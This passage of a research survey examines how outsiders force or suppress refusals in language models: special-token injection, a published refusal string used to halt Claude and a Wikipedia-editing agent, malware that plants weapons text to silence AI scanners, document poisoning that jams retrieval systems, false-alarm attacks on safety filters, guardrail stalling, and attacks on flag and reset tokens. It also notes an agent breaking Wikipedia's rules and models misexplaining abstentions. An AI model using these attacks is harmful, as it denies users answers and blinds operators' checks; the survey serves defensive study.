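Seven months earlier, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. They took attacks that worked on Qwen3-8B with forged markers but failed without them, and split each marker into single characters. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent, whereas removing the brackets from the markers reduced it to 0.05 per cent. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags and doesn't need the special tokens themselves.

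Zhan and colleagues repeated the character-by-character split on their own cases. On Qwen3-8B, the probability again barely changed, falling from 99.998 to 99.860 per cent. But when they let the model respond freely and counted successful attacks, the same split lowered the success rate by 54 points. On Llama-3.1, the probability also fell, by 40 points.

Both average probabilities for Qwen3-8B are close to 100 per cent, but taken at face value they correspond to odds of about 50,000 to 1 and 700 to 1, a roughly seventyfold drop. The measurement also leaves out the model's decision to call a tool at all, because Zhan and colleagues wrote the beginning of the tool call themselves and then read off which tool the model would name. In a real conversation, the model has to make that decision first, and it may reason its way to something else.

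The repeat may not match the original exactly. Deng and colleagues describe their figure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call, whereas Zhan and colleagues supplied that token and read the name after it. If the original measured only the opening token, its figure would be an even weaker guide to the attack's success, because that token doesn't indicate which tool comes next.

Although their conclusions differ, both groups found that the visible form of the markers matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B. It was a mistake to generalise from that model and from a measure that was already near its maximum. On the other three model families, the reserved ids account for most of the attack's success.

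### The tokenizer option and its gap

Hugging Face's software has an option that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. According to the *Tokenizer* documentation, the option is off by default, so special tokens stay whole unless an operator turns it on. The option has existed since August 2023, a year before Karpathy's warning.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, is stricter and by default raises an error if a text contains a special token. According to a comment in the copy of its code on Gemfury, someone could use special tokens to "trick a model". The error protects the model, but it can also block harmless work. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the programming-tool maker Sourcegraph, a user called krzysztop asked for a way around such an error. The user's files contained the markers because they were exercises for learning about language models. The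 reply was that the block was deliberate, to prevent prompt injection. Encoding the markers as ordinary text would have let the user work on the files without giving the markers any special status.

The Hugging Face option has a different weakness, which is that it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares special. Many models also have tool-protocol tokens, which mark where a tool call or its result begins and ends, and developers often declare these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. The tokenizer still converts them to their single ids when the option is on, and it gives no warning.

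Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their technical criteria. Many share a tokenizer, so there were only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option left intact at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could place in the input. They count the tokens that mark the start and end of a model's reasoning as tool-protocol tokens. The option left no such tokens intact in Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it did in Qwen3 and GLM-4.5.

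A forged block made only of these tokens was 18 to 51 points weaker as an attack than the forged message in the main experiment. But the reserved ids still added 9 to 20 points to the block's success on the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested. Switching on the option would not protect an operator from that part of the attack, even though an agent is most likely to encounter text from strangers in tool results.

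To close this gap, Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that treats trusted and untrusted text separately and never produces a reserved id from the untrusted part. It needs no retraining. It left every token unchanged in 545 attack-free tool results from AgentDojo, so it should not affect ordinary tool results like these. Attackers can still recover much of the effect without reserved ids, so correct encoding reduces the risk but does not remove it.

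### Would an abstention token work the same way?

These experiments concern markers in the input, but software that acts on an abstention token checks the model's reply. If a customer types "[refuse]" and the tokenizer converts it to the reserved id, a correctly built check won't react to it. The typed token could matter only by changing what the model generates.

Whether typing [IDK] would make a model abstain depends on how the model learned the token. In [IDK]-tuning, the model learns to predict the token but never receives it in its input text. Training therefore has little chance to shape the vector the model would look up for a typed [IDK], which may stay close to its random starting values. Models that use the same vectors for input and output are an exception. In other models, a typed [IDK] might do nothing or disturb the model in some unrelated way, but there is little reason to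 expect it to mean "I don't know".

A refusal token is a more likely candidate. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), which introduced [refuse], the model receives the token as input while it learns to write the rest of the refusal, so the token's vector does become associated with refusing. But this association forms only at the start of the model's own reply, so an interface that lets users write the beginning of a reply deserves more caution than one that accepts only messages.

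It is harder to predict what the refusal token would do in the middle of a customer's question or a web page. The results for role markers give some reason for concern, because forged markers worked inside tool results, where real message boundaries don't normally occur either. But a forged role marker makes sense wherever it appears, since it marks the start of a new message, while a refusal token in the middle of a question has no reply after it to turn into a refusal. The model was also trained far more on role markers than on a token added in a short extra round of training.

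Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby endoftext*, reported that GPT-4 ignored the end-of-document token when it appeared in a user's message. When the model produced the token itself, it broke off and started writing about obesity, an unrelated topic. Carlini could only guess at the cause, and OpenAI's software may have removed the token from the user's message before the model received it. The episode shows that the same token can have different effects in a user's message and in the model's output, but it doesn't prove that models ignore control tokens in their input.

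We found no published test of a trained abstention token in the input. The closest experiment is in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), which studied agents whose search tool refuses to return results. The search results could not answer the questions, so abstaining was usually the right response. Two agents, Haiku and Qwen3-8B, abstained on an average of 79.5 per cent of these questions when the tool returned a bare refusal token, and 79.4 per cent when it returned an empty list. A refusal with an explanation raised the rate to 83.7 per cent, and one worded as a directive raised it further.

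The bare token therefore had no effect beyond that of the absence of results, while ordinary sentences did. But the experiment varied the wording of the refusal, not its encoding, and the agents had good reason to abstain anyway. It doesn't show whether a reserved id could make a model decline a question it can answer. Zhan and colleagues' method could settle this for the public [IDK]-tuned models and the Llama 3 version with refusal tokens.

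Until someone runs that test, developers can avoid the question by ensuring that a stranger's text never produces the token's reserved id. The Hugging Face option does this only if the developer has declared the abstention token special, and the standard function for adding a token to the vocabulary leaves that setting off. However, if the token is special, software set to skip special tokens will drop it when turning the reply back into text, and a program that looks for "[IDK]" in that text will miss the abstention. A program that checks the reply's ids instead avoids this problem.

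## Can outsiders force a model to decline?

Outsiders have stopped language models from answering, both in commercial products and in experiments. None of the documented cases involved a trained abstention token, and only one clearly depended on reserved token ids. The others used a provider's published test string, a passage about weapons, or a document that made the answer look doubtful. Splitting typed markers into ordinary tokens doesn't protect against such passages or documents, because their wording is enough to stop the model from answering.

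### A published string that halted Claude

Anthropic's classifiers can cut off a Claude model's reply halfway, without an explanatory message, and programs built on Claude have to handle this. Anthropic published a "special test string" that produced a refusal when sent as the prompt, so that programmers could test their software without writing a forbidden prompt each time.

The string also worked inside other material. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists support tickets, wiki pages, log files and shared chats as places where an outsider could leave it for Claude to read. Frichette attributes the risk to applications that put untrusted text into the prompt without safeguards, and doesn't call it a vulnerability in Claude.

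People soon used the string to keep Claude away from their websites. Aphyr, a blogger who wanted less machine-written spam, added it to every page of a personal site. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat interface paused the conversation and displayed a message that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. The string worked only in certain positions on a page, and Claude often read a stored copy instead of the current page.

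In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor used the string against TomWikiAssist, an account that had been creating articles in breach of Wikipedia's rules. The account admitted to being an AI agent built on Claude. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent fell silent afterwards, and another editor then blocked the account.

*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes the same episode. Each time the agent's scheduled program fetched its talk page, the session died. Finding the cause took twelve hours, partly because the logs recorded usage policy violations, which suggested a problem with the agent's behaviour rather than with someone else's comment. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because the string was already in the stored history. The operator cleared that history and changed the software to replace the string before it reached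 the model. A machine-written account deserves some caution, but The Wikipedian reports independent evidence for the repair. When an editor tried the string again days later, the agent kept going and complained about the editor's conduct, and the public record of its code showed a change between the two attacks.

One occurrence of the string could block a conversation until the program removed that turn from the history. Chat programs usually resend the whole history with every new message, so each later request also contained the string and ended the same way.

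Failing to notice that a model has stopped could harm a business more than the interruption itself. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considers a model that reads a submitted document and decides which checks to run on it. If the document's footer contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks, and the record can look like that of a completed run. A supplier could have avoided an audit this way, although Olejnik describes this only as a possibility.

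Olejnik calls such strings "reserved tokens", but nothing published shows that this one was an entry in Claude's vocabulary. Anthropic's service could have recognised it with a program that searched the text for those exact characters, so the episode isn't evidence about what a reserved id does inside a model.

Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had patched the behaviour and the string no longer triggered a refusal. A provider can easily retire a test string because no customer needs to discuss it, but it can't do the same with the filters behind real refusals, which some ordinary text triggers.

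### Malware that provokes a refusal

Many software teams ask a language model to read a downloaded package before anyone installs it. In June 2026, security researchers found malicious packages that opened with text about nuclear and biological weapons. Ferreira (2026) described them in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. Cohen (2026) analysed a sample from the related Shai-Hulud worm for the security company JFrog in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*.

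Attackers had previously used planted text to tell a scanner that the file was safe. The new text, which made no claim about the file, was apparently meant to provoke a refusal so that the scanner would deliver no verdict.

Cohen gave the same file to several models. Claude refused every time, whether he used the chatbot, the API or the coding agent. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a safety filter blocked Gemini's reply through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Qwen model running locally read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

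Cohen watched some of the blocked models' replies form, and they had already pointed out the suspicious code when a separate safety filter erased them and substituted a refusal. A refusal therefore did not mean that the model had missed the malware. JFrog ran these tests itself on one file, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

The attacker benefits if the scanner then records "no answer" as "nothing found", but if it passes the file to a person, the planted text has only drawn attention to the file. In *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, Schneier (2026) quotes an analysis that describes the method as practical against naive systems that consult a language model first, but "not a magical bypass against static detection". Conventional scanners match known patterns or observe what a program does, and a paragraph about weapons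 doesn't affect either. In Cohen's sample, one warning sign was that a package supposedly containing only type definitions ran code during installation.

Other attackers had adopted the idea by the end of the summer. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 31 August 2026) reported a malicious script that contained a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, which used it against a target in Ukraine. ESET describes an attempt, which is evidence that the group expected an AI scanner but doesn't show that the scanner refused. ESET also mentions a package that repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window. That could end an analysis without causing a refusal.

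Fortune (2026) reported in June that when a filter flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic would visibly pass it to another model, Opus 4.8, and would give programmers a reason for each refusal. An outsider who triggered such a filter might then downgrade the user to another model instead of blocking the response entirely. A visible reason would also have shortened the Wikipedia agent's twelve-hour search.

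### Special tokens that crash the server

*Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, showed that special tokens typed into a chat message could crash the software that runs a model. The tokenizer converted the typed tokens to their reserved ids. The software then treated them as tokens that its own code had inserted, and failed because the rest of the request didn't match.

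In vLLM, one short text message brought down the whole engine, and the attacker didn't need to log in to send it. A single copy of such software may serve hundreds of people, so the message could cut off everyone else using it. The abstract for the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) lists six affected open frameworks, as well as platforms from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others.

By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed the problem. Several other projects had not replied, one had decided it was not a vulnerability, and Meta had classed it as an attack that users could inflict only on themselves.

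A crashed server returns an error without the model deciding whether to answer, so software that counts abstentions would not count the crash as one. Ding and colleagues also built an automated tool to search for ways to leak or manipulate other users' conversations, and it found none. They could not see the services' internals and called for deeper research, so this result is weak evidence that such attacks are impossible.

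The slides also complicate the advice to turn on Hugging Face's option for encoding special tokens as ordinary text. Ding and colleagues say that almost no open models use it and that the serving software fails to start when it is on.

### Documents that jam a retrieval system

Many assistants search a collection of documents and have the model answer from what they find. If anyone can add to the collection, as with customer reviews, an outsider can add a document that makes the model decline to answer. For example, a restaurant owner might want an assistant to say it has no information about complaints. Unlike a false answer, "I don't know" gives customers no claim to check against other sources.

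Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested this with 100 questions from each of two collections, Natural Questions (2.6 million Wikipedia documents) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web documents). For each question, they planted one document in the collection, and the system gave the model the five documents that best matched the question. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before they planted the document but not after. Another language model judged whether each reply was an answer.

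The planted document was among the five documents in more than 97 per cent of cases and never appeared for an unrelated question. The table gives the range of success rates, in per cent, across two search methods and three kinds of refusal.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60–72 | 58–65 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52–60 | 51–57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59–73 | 44–54 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44–51 | 41–54 |
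| Vicuna-13B | 34–50 | 31–44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32–45 | 28–44 |

In one case, Llama-2-7B was asked how many seasons of the series "Goliath" Amazon had. It had answered this question before. With the planted document present, it replied with an apology and said that the material gave no number of seasons, so a user would have no reason to suspect interference.

These documents gave the model no instruction. Shafran and colleagues found their wording by automated trial and error, which took an average of 160 rounds of 32 new variants, or roughly 5,000 queries to the system per document. They also tried a plain instruction to decline, which needs no trial and error. It jammed up to 90 per cent of questions, but its success depended heavily on the excuse it specified. On Llama-2-13B, with one of the search methods on Natural Questions, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time when the excuse was a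 lack of information, 55 per cent for possible harm and 51 per cent for misleading content. Lack of information may have worked best partly because the system's own instructions told the model to reply "I don't know" when it could not answer.

The optimised documents read like gibberish, so a filter that measures how predictable a text is could separate them from genuine ones almost perfectly. They also depended on the exact wording of the question. When someone rephrased the question, the success rate fell to between 2 and 16 per cent, even though the search usually still found the document.

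Documents that worked on the small models didn't transfer well either, jamming at most 13 per cent of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. When Shafran and colleagues optimised documents directly against three commercial models, they jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and companies have since replaced all these models. The experiment showed in 2024 that one jamming document can outweigh four genuine ones, but it doesn't measure the risk to an assistant built on a model from late 2026.

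Shafran and colleagues also suggest that safety training makes jamming easier. Of the three models they compared on a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama-2-7B ranked highest and was the easiest to jam. But a pattern among three models could easily be chance, and several other safety benchmarks didn't match the ranking.

### Vague answers in place of refusals

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that led the model to reply fluently without committing to an answer. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. With this attack, a patient who asks the pharmacy assistant about a dose might receive two paragraphs on how the sources differ, with no number. The patient would learn nothing useful, and the software would have no abstention to detect.

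The planted documents were in natural prose and made the matter look disputed. A language model scored each reply for whether it resolved the question, how specific it was and how much information it contained. Zhang and colleagues counted replies in one band of scores as vague and those in a lower band as refusals. They kept up to 100 questions that the system answered properly without interference from each of Natural Questions, FiQA (financial questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

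These are the results for Llama-2-7B, in per cent of questions, beside those of the 2024 jamming method under the same conditions:

| Questions | 2024 method: vague | 2024 method: refused | New method: vague | New method: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 39.0 | 33.3 | 92.3 | 1.0 |
| FiQA | 75.7 | 14.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 26.7 | 38.0 | 79.9 | 13.7 |

Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B gave vague replies at similar rates, between 82 and 98 per cent. The comparison favours the new method, since the older one was built to cause refusals rather than vague replies. The new method also searched for documents that moved the usefulness score into the vague range, and the researchers measured success with the same score, so the attack could have been fitted to that particular scorer. To guard against this, they had four graduate students check the scoring and repeated it with other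 models as judges, and they report that the results held up.

The new documents avoided most of the weaknesses of the old ones. On Natural Questions, a filter for unnatural text did little better than chance at picking them out. On FiQA, the planted documents looked more natural than the genuine ones. In a setup with a different search method, rewording the question lowered the rate of vague replies on Natural Questions only from 96.7 to 91.3 per cent. Giving Llama-2-7B ten documents instead of four didn't reduce the effect.

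A standard refusal classifier found almost no refusals in the affected replies, even on HotpotQA, where about one in seven of Llama-2-7B's replies fell in the lowest band for usefulness. A system that looks for refusal phrases would have recorded nearly all these replies as answers. A check for an abstention token might miss them too, if the model wrote its vague reply without the token. However, the main models date from 2023, and the tests on newer commercial models were small. The attack also requires permission to add documents, which outsiders don't have in a closed, vetted collection.

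### Safety filters and false alarms

Safety filters sometimes block harmless requests even when no attacker is involved. Shafran and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where "Sex and the City" takes place because the question triggered a filter for sexual content. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao asked whether an attacker could cause such errors deliberately.

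The researchers added a short phrase to harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems, and counted how often the filter blocked them. The main targets were three versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. With access to the weights of Llama Guard 3, they found phrases of about 40 characters that blocked 98.8 per cent of requests. When they allowed only English words, phrases of about 30 characters still blocked 97.4 per cent. The phrases weren't obvious requests for something harmful, and they worked best on short requests.

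Newer versions of the filter were easier to trigger. With the phrase at a random place in the request, the attack succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time on the first Llama Guard, 79.6 per cent on the second and 83.5 per cent on the third. One likely reason is that developers usually judge a filter by the harmful requests it misses. Zhang, Xiong and Mao argue that developers have paid too little attention to false alarms.

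The best phrases found without access to the weights blocked 85 to 87 per cent of requests on Llama Guard 3, 52.7 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 15.5 per cent on GPT-4o. Phrases developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7 per cent on GPT-4o, so an attack on an open filter may fail almost completely on a commercial model. The paper's suggestion that reasoning protects GPT-4o is doubtful, because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense.

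The attacker also needed unusual access. The phrase had to be in the victim's own requests, for instance because the attacker had altered a settings file on the victim's computer or persuaded the victim to adopt a doctored prompt template. Someone who can edit a person's files could break the program instead. Zhang, Xiong and Mao reply that a stream of refusals is less conspicuous than a crash. That is plausible, but the attack is still limited to people who have already got past other protections. They also tested refusals planted through training data, which require a different kind of access.

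In a newer experiment, the attacker only had to plant text in a page or file that an agent would read. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied language models used as guardrails for agents. Such a guardrail reads what the agent has found and is about to do, writes an analysis, and then allows or blocks the action. The planted text resembled the guardrail's method of analysis, and the guardrail kept extending its reasoning.

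Zhou and colleagues developed the text on one open guardrail and then tried it on eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. The guardrails wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual, compared with at most 1.2 times under six earlier methods of slowing models down. In working agents, the longest delays ranged from 18 times the normal wait for a desktop agent to 148 times in a system of several agents. When agents shared one guardrail, a single planted document also delayed agents that had never read it.

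This attack causes delay, but it can turn into a forced refusal. If an operator caps how long the guardrail may reason, they must decide what happens when it reaches the cap without a verdict. Allowing the action would let an attacker bypass the check by stalling it, while blocking the action would let an attacker force the guardrail to refuse legitimate work. Using a more capable model as the guardrail isn't an easy fix, because such models sometimes followed the planted structure more faithfully and reasoned for even longer.

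### When an extra answer option is enough

The way a question is written may also make a model decline more often, even without hostile text. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem stated some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer.

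Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano changed most. On the harder of the two problem sets, its accuracy fell from 61.9 to 23.2 per cent, and it chose "Unknown" for 69.4 per cent of the problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost between 9 and 25 points, depending on the set. The extra option made little difference on ordinary four-answer multiple-choice questions.

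Ling and colleagues call this Abstention Inflation. The effect barely depended on the word "Unknown", since the models chose an unrelated replacement such as "Cerulean" almost as often. In one reply, a model explained that it would use the replacement as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Did the models really know the answers? The researchers took the problems on which a model had abstained and asked again without the third option. The models got about 66 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. If a model knew a share $s$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then

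$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.66, \qquad s = 0.32$$

On this simple assumption, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined and were guessing at the rest. So some abstentions withheld an answer the model could give, while many may have reflected real doubt. The reply about "Cerulean" also fits this reading, since that model was trying to express uncertainty. A prompt without a third option also gives the model useful information, because it implies that the conclusion must be either true or false.

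The models' written reasoning gives stronger support to Ling and colleagues. In 40.6 per cent of the abstentions, an automated reader judged that the reasoning had already reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown". This reader often made mistakes, although the researchers checked 300 cases by hand. When they asked the models to explain their abstentions, the models attributed them to the problem being unanswerable at least 94.6 per cent of the time. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to distinguish real doubt from an effect of the prompt.

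No attacker took part in this experiment. Whoever writes the question, such as a firm that wants its assistant to return "cannot determine" more often, could exploit the effect most directly. A web page might have a similar effect by suggesting a third possibility, but this experiment did not test that.

### What each outsider had to control

The cases differ in the kind of text they needed and in where the outsider had to put it.

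| Case | Text that caused the effect | What the outsider had to control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test string | one exact string that the service recognised | any text that Claude would read | a halted conversation |
| Malware of 2026 | ordinary text about weapons | the file under inspection | a refusal on some services |
| Token injection | special tokens with reserved ids | one chat message | a crashed server |
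| Retrieval jamming | gibberish or a plain instruction | one document in the collection | "I don't know" or a refusal |
| Vague answers | fluent ordinary text | one document in the collection | a reply with no clear answer |
| False alarms | a short phrase | the victim's own requests | a refusal |
| Stalled guardrail | ordinary text that resembles a safety analysis | a page or file that the agent reads | a long delay |
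| Abstention Inflation | one more answer option | the wording of the question | "Unknown" |

The malware authors had the easiest position, since the scanner has to read the file they wrote. Planting documents was somewhat harder, because the outsider needed permission to add to the collection and a good guess at the question. Both methods that searched for effective wording also relied on many trial queries, which a service can notice or limit. The attack on Llama Guard 3 had a 98.8 per cent success rate, but it required both the filter's weights and control over the victim's requests.

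The classifiers that stopped Claude and the filters that erased the malware analyses worked outside the model, so they could have blocked a reply whatever probability the model gave to a token such as [refuse]. The planted documents, by contrast, acted on the model itself. In an [IDK]-tuned model, a document that makes the facts look disputed could plausibly raise the probability of [IDK], but it could also lead the model to write a vague paragraph without [IDK]. None of these experiments measured an abstention token's probability, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

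## Can outsiders stop a model from signalling doubt?

Nobody appears to have published an attack that suppresses [IDK] or [refuse]. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found the papers that introduced the two tokens, one by Cohen and colleagues and the other titled *Refusal Tokens*, but no attack on either token. The searches could have missed an attack described elsewhere, such as in a blog post or a conference talk. The closest match, Xiao's *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), used false warnings in ordinary text to make agents decline legitimate tasks, which induces abstention rather than suppressing it.

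The most useful evidence comes from attacks on special tokens that signal harm. Some evidence also comes from models that abstain in ordinary words.

### When the prompt discourages abstention

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested models on a clinical transcript that provably contained no information about the answer, so the right response was to abstain. The weakest model, Llama-8B, abstained 91 per cent of the time when the prompt explicitly allowed it to, and 58 per cent when the prompt did not. Without that permission, it also confidently fabricated answers about six times as often.

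An outsider usually can't delete the permission to abstain, because it is in the operator's instructions, but can add text that presses the model to answer. The study also tested such pressure, using three wordings of each kind. GPT-5.2's abstention rate dropped to 18 per cent under one wording of one kind of pressure, but not under the other two. Testing only that wording would have suggested a weakness that the model doesn't generally have. But an attacker needs only one wording that works, so the drop still matters if it is repeatable.

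These models had no abstention token. The same pressure might lower the probability of [IDK] in a model that has one, or it might change only the model's wording.

### A flag for harmful text

Xhonneux and colleagues trained a model to add a red flag token when it writes something harmful. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to replace a harmful answer with a refusal, and an attack that gets the model to begin its reply by agreeing can undo this. The red flag training left the answer unchanged apart from the added token, so that the provider could detect the harmful reply and withhold it.

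They took harmful replies, inserted the flag at a random place and trained the model to predict it at the steps leading up to that place. The loss has three parts:

$$L = 3\,L_{\text{flag}} + D_{\text{after}} + 8\,D_{\text{harmless}}$$

$L_{\text{flag}}$ is the sum of $-\log p_{\text{flag}}$ over those steps, so it shrinks as the flag becomes more probable. The other two parts measure how far the model's predictions differ from the original model's in the text after the flag and in harmless conversations. They train the model to write as it did before, apart from the flag.

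The provider watches the flag's probability because the token may never appear. Suppose the flag has a probability of 0.002 at every step of a 200-token reply. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the flag has only about a one in three chance of appearing. A provider with a threshold of 0.001 would catch the reply at the first step. Watching the probability also works on prefilled text. The model cannot insert the flag into text that the user wrote, but the provider can still compute the flag's probability at each point in it.

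As with [refuse], a low threshold makes the flag harder to suppress but easier to force. The thresholds were 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5, and 0.01 for Mistral. If the flag has a probability of 0.5 on a harmful passage, an attacker has to cut its odds by a factor of about 1,000 on the first two models, or about 100 on Mistral, to suppress it. Xhonneux and colleagues didn't test attacks that force the flag onto harmless replies.

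Several attacks were tested on 159 harmful requests. A defence succeeded if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold. The defence was nearly perfect on all three models against prefilling and repeated sampling (sending the same request up to 16 times). The original models did worse, so the flag caught replies that ordinary refusal had let through.

Attackers with access to the weights did better. One attack disabled refusal by altering the model's internal activity. It succeeded on Mistral and Phi-3.5, but the flag still worked on Llama. Another attack gave the model optimised vectors that correspond to no real token. It succeeded on Mistral, but on Llama it often produced incoherent text, which makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who can only send text cannot carry out either attack, and Xhonneux and colleagues included them to find the method's limits.

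All of these attacks tried to make the model comply with a harmful request, and none tried to lower the probability of the flag. The near-perfect results therefore don't show how well the flag would withstand an attacker who knew about it. The researchers also left out automated searches for hostile text, because these couldn't break even the original Llama model.

The flag still worked in longer conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues added harmful requests to the end of 50 harmless chats, some nearly 2,000 tokens long, and the flag's probability didn't fall as the chats got longer. In one experiment, an attacker used a fine-tuning service to remove Llama's safety training. The provider then reapplied a stored copy of the flag training, which restored much of the protection, although catching more harmful replies meant flagging more harmless ones.

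In that experiment, a version that always placed the flag at the start of the reply did about as well against prefilling and sampling, but much worse after the harmful retraining. The [refuse] token also comes at the start, so it may have the same weakness, although it is trained differently.

### A token that restarts the reply

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a way to take back what they had written. When a reply becomes unsafe, the model produces [RESET] and starts again. The software deletes everything up to the token and sends the user only the second attempt. In one example, someone asks for a manifesto urging workers to commit violence. The model writes "Sure", resets, and asks the person to explain what they want in a non-violent way.

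Training the models on examples of resetting was not enough to make them do it often. Gemma-2-2B then reset on only 2.4 per cent of harmful test requests, and Llama-3-8B on 0.2 per cent. A second stage trained them to prefer a reset when it made the reply safer, which raised the rates to 60.6 and 49.9 per cent respectively. Unsafe replies were then less common than in models trained on the same data without the token, at 6.1 per cent rather than 10.8 for Gemma and 1.5 per cent rather than 5.2 for Llama.

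Zhang and colleagues then assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and knows about [RESET], but must get the provider's own service to produce harmful text. They tested three existing classes of attack and one designed to keep the token from appearing. The table gives, in per cent, the attack success rates without and with the token and the share of replies in which the model reset. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training.

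| Attack class | Gemma: without / with | Gemma: resets | Llama: without / with | Llama: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4 / 11.6 | 92.7 | 85.0 / 2.6 | 98.9 |
| Automated text search | 77.0 / 32.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 / 16.5 | 69.0 |
| Automated rewriting of jailbreaks | 82.0 / 60.0 | 23.5 | 84.0 / 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Attack aimed at [RESET] | 82.0 / 27.5 | 34.5 | 73.0 / 21.0 | 36.5 |

Knowing about the token helped the attacker little. Compared with the ordinary text search, the informed attack's success rate was 4.5 points lower on Gemma and 4.5 points higher on Llama. But the models reset much less often under the informed attack, with Llama's rate falling from 69.0 to 36.5 per cent. This is the closest published result to an outsider's text suppressing a special token that a model should have produced. It isn't conclusive, because the reset rate also falls when a model declines from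 the start and has no need to reset.

Zhang and colleagues say the token resists attack because it can appear at any step. An attacker has to suppress it throughout the reply, even as the reply becomes more obviously harmful. A [refuse] token at the start of a reply lacks this advantage.

The rewritten jailbreaks were more effective than the attack aimed at the token. They were long prompts unlike anything in the training data, which may be why the models handled them badly. Llama reset in 84.5 per cent of cases and the attack succeeded in 37.0 per cent, so in at least 21.5 per cent the model reset and still gave an unsafe reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a provider could send a fixed refusal after every reset, which would have cut this attack's success rate to at most 15.5 per cent.

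Repeated attempts also made the defence less effective. When the researchers sampled ten replies to each harmful request, with no other attack, Llama gave at least one unsafe reply to 16 per cent of the requests and Gemma to 39 per cent. Without the token, the figures were 66 per cent for Llama and more than 80 per cent for Gemma.

Someone who can change the token's score can suppress the token without clever text. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the score of [RESET] by 20, which practically rules the token out, Llama gave twice as many unsafe replies to ordinary harmful requests. An operator has a reason to lower the score a little, because resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on these requests. Lowering it by 5 removed most of that delay and kept safety at a similar level.

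In a follow-up, *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the harmful passage, so that the user doesn't lose several pages of good text because of one offensive sentence. Under prefilling attacks on a public set of 300 harmful requests, the four models failed 5.0 to 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.0 to 77.0 per cent for ordinary chat versions. The researchers didn't test an attack aimed at the new tokens.

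Zhang and colleagues and Sel and colleagues both assume that attackers can't put special tokens into the prompt or change those tokens' probabilities. By default, many open models' tokenizers do allow special tokens in the prompt. In *Mind the Inconspicuous*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that such tokens can move both harmful and harmless requests towards the boundary between answering and refusing. A provider that doesn't filter them therefore can't rely on the success rates in the table.

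### Control below the level of the token

Someone with access to a model's internal activity might not need to target a token, because the token's score is computed from that activity. They could instead change a direction, which is the average difference in activity between two kinds of prompt, such as answerable and unanswerable questions. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a direction while the model runs, as Alagharu and colleagues did for categories of refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing one direction largely disabled safety refusals, while adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

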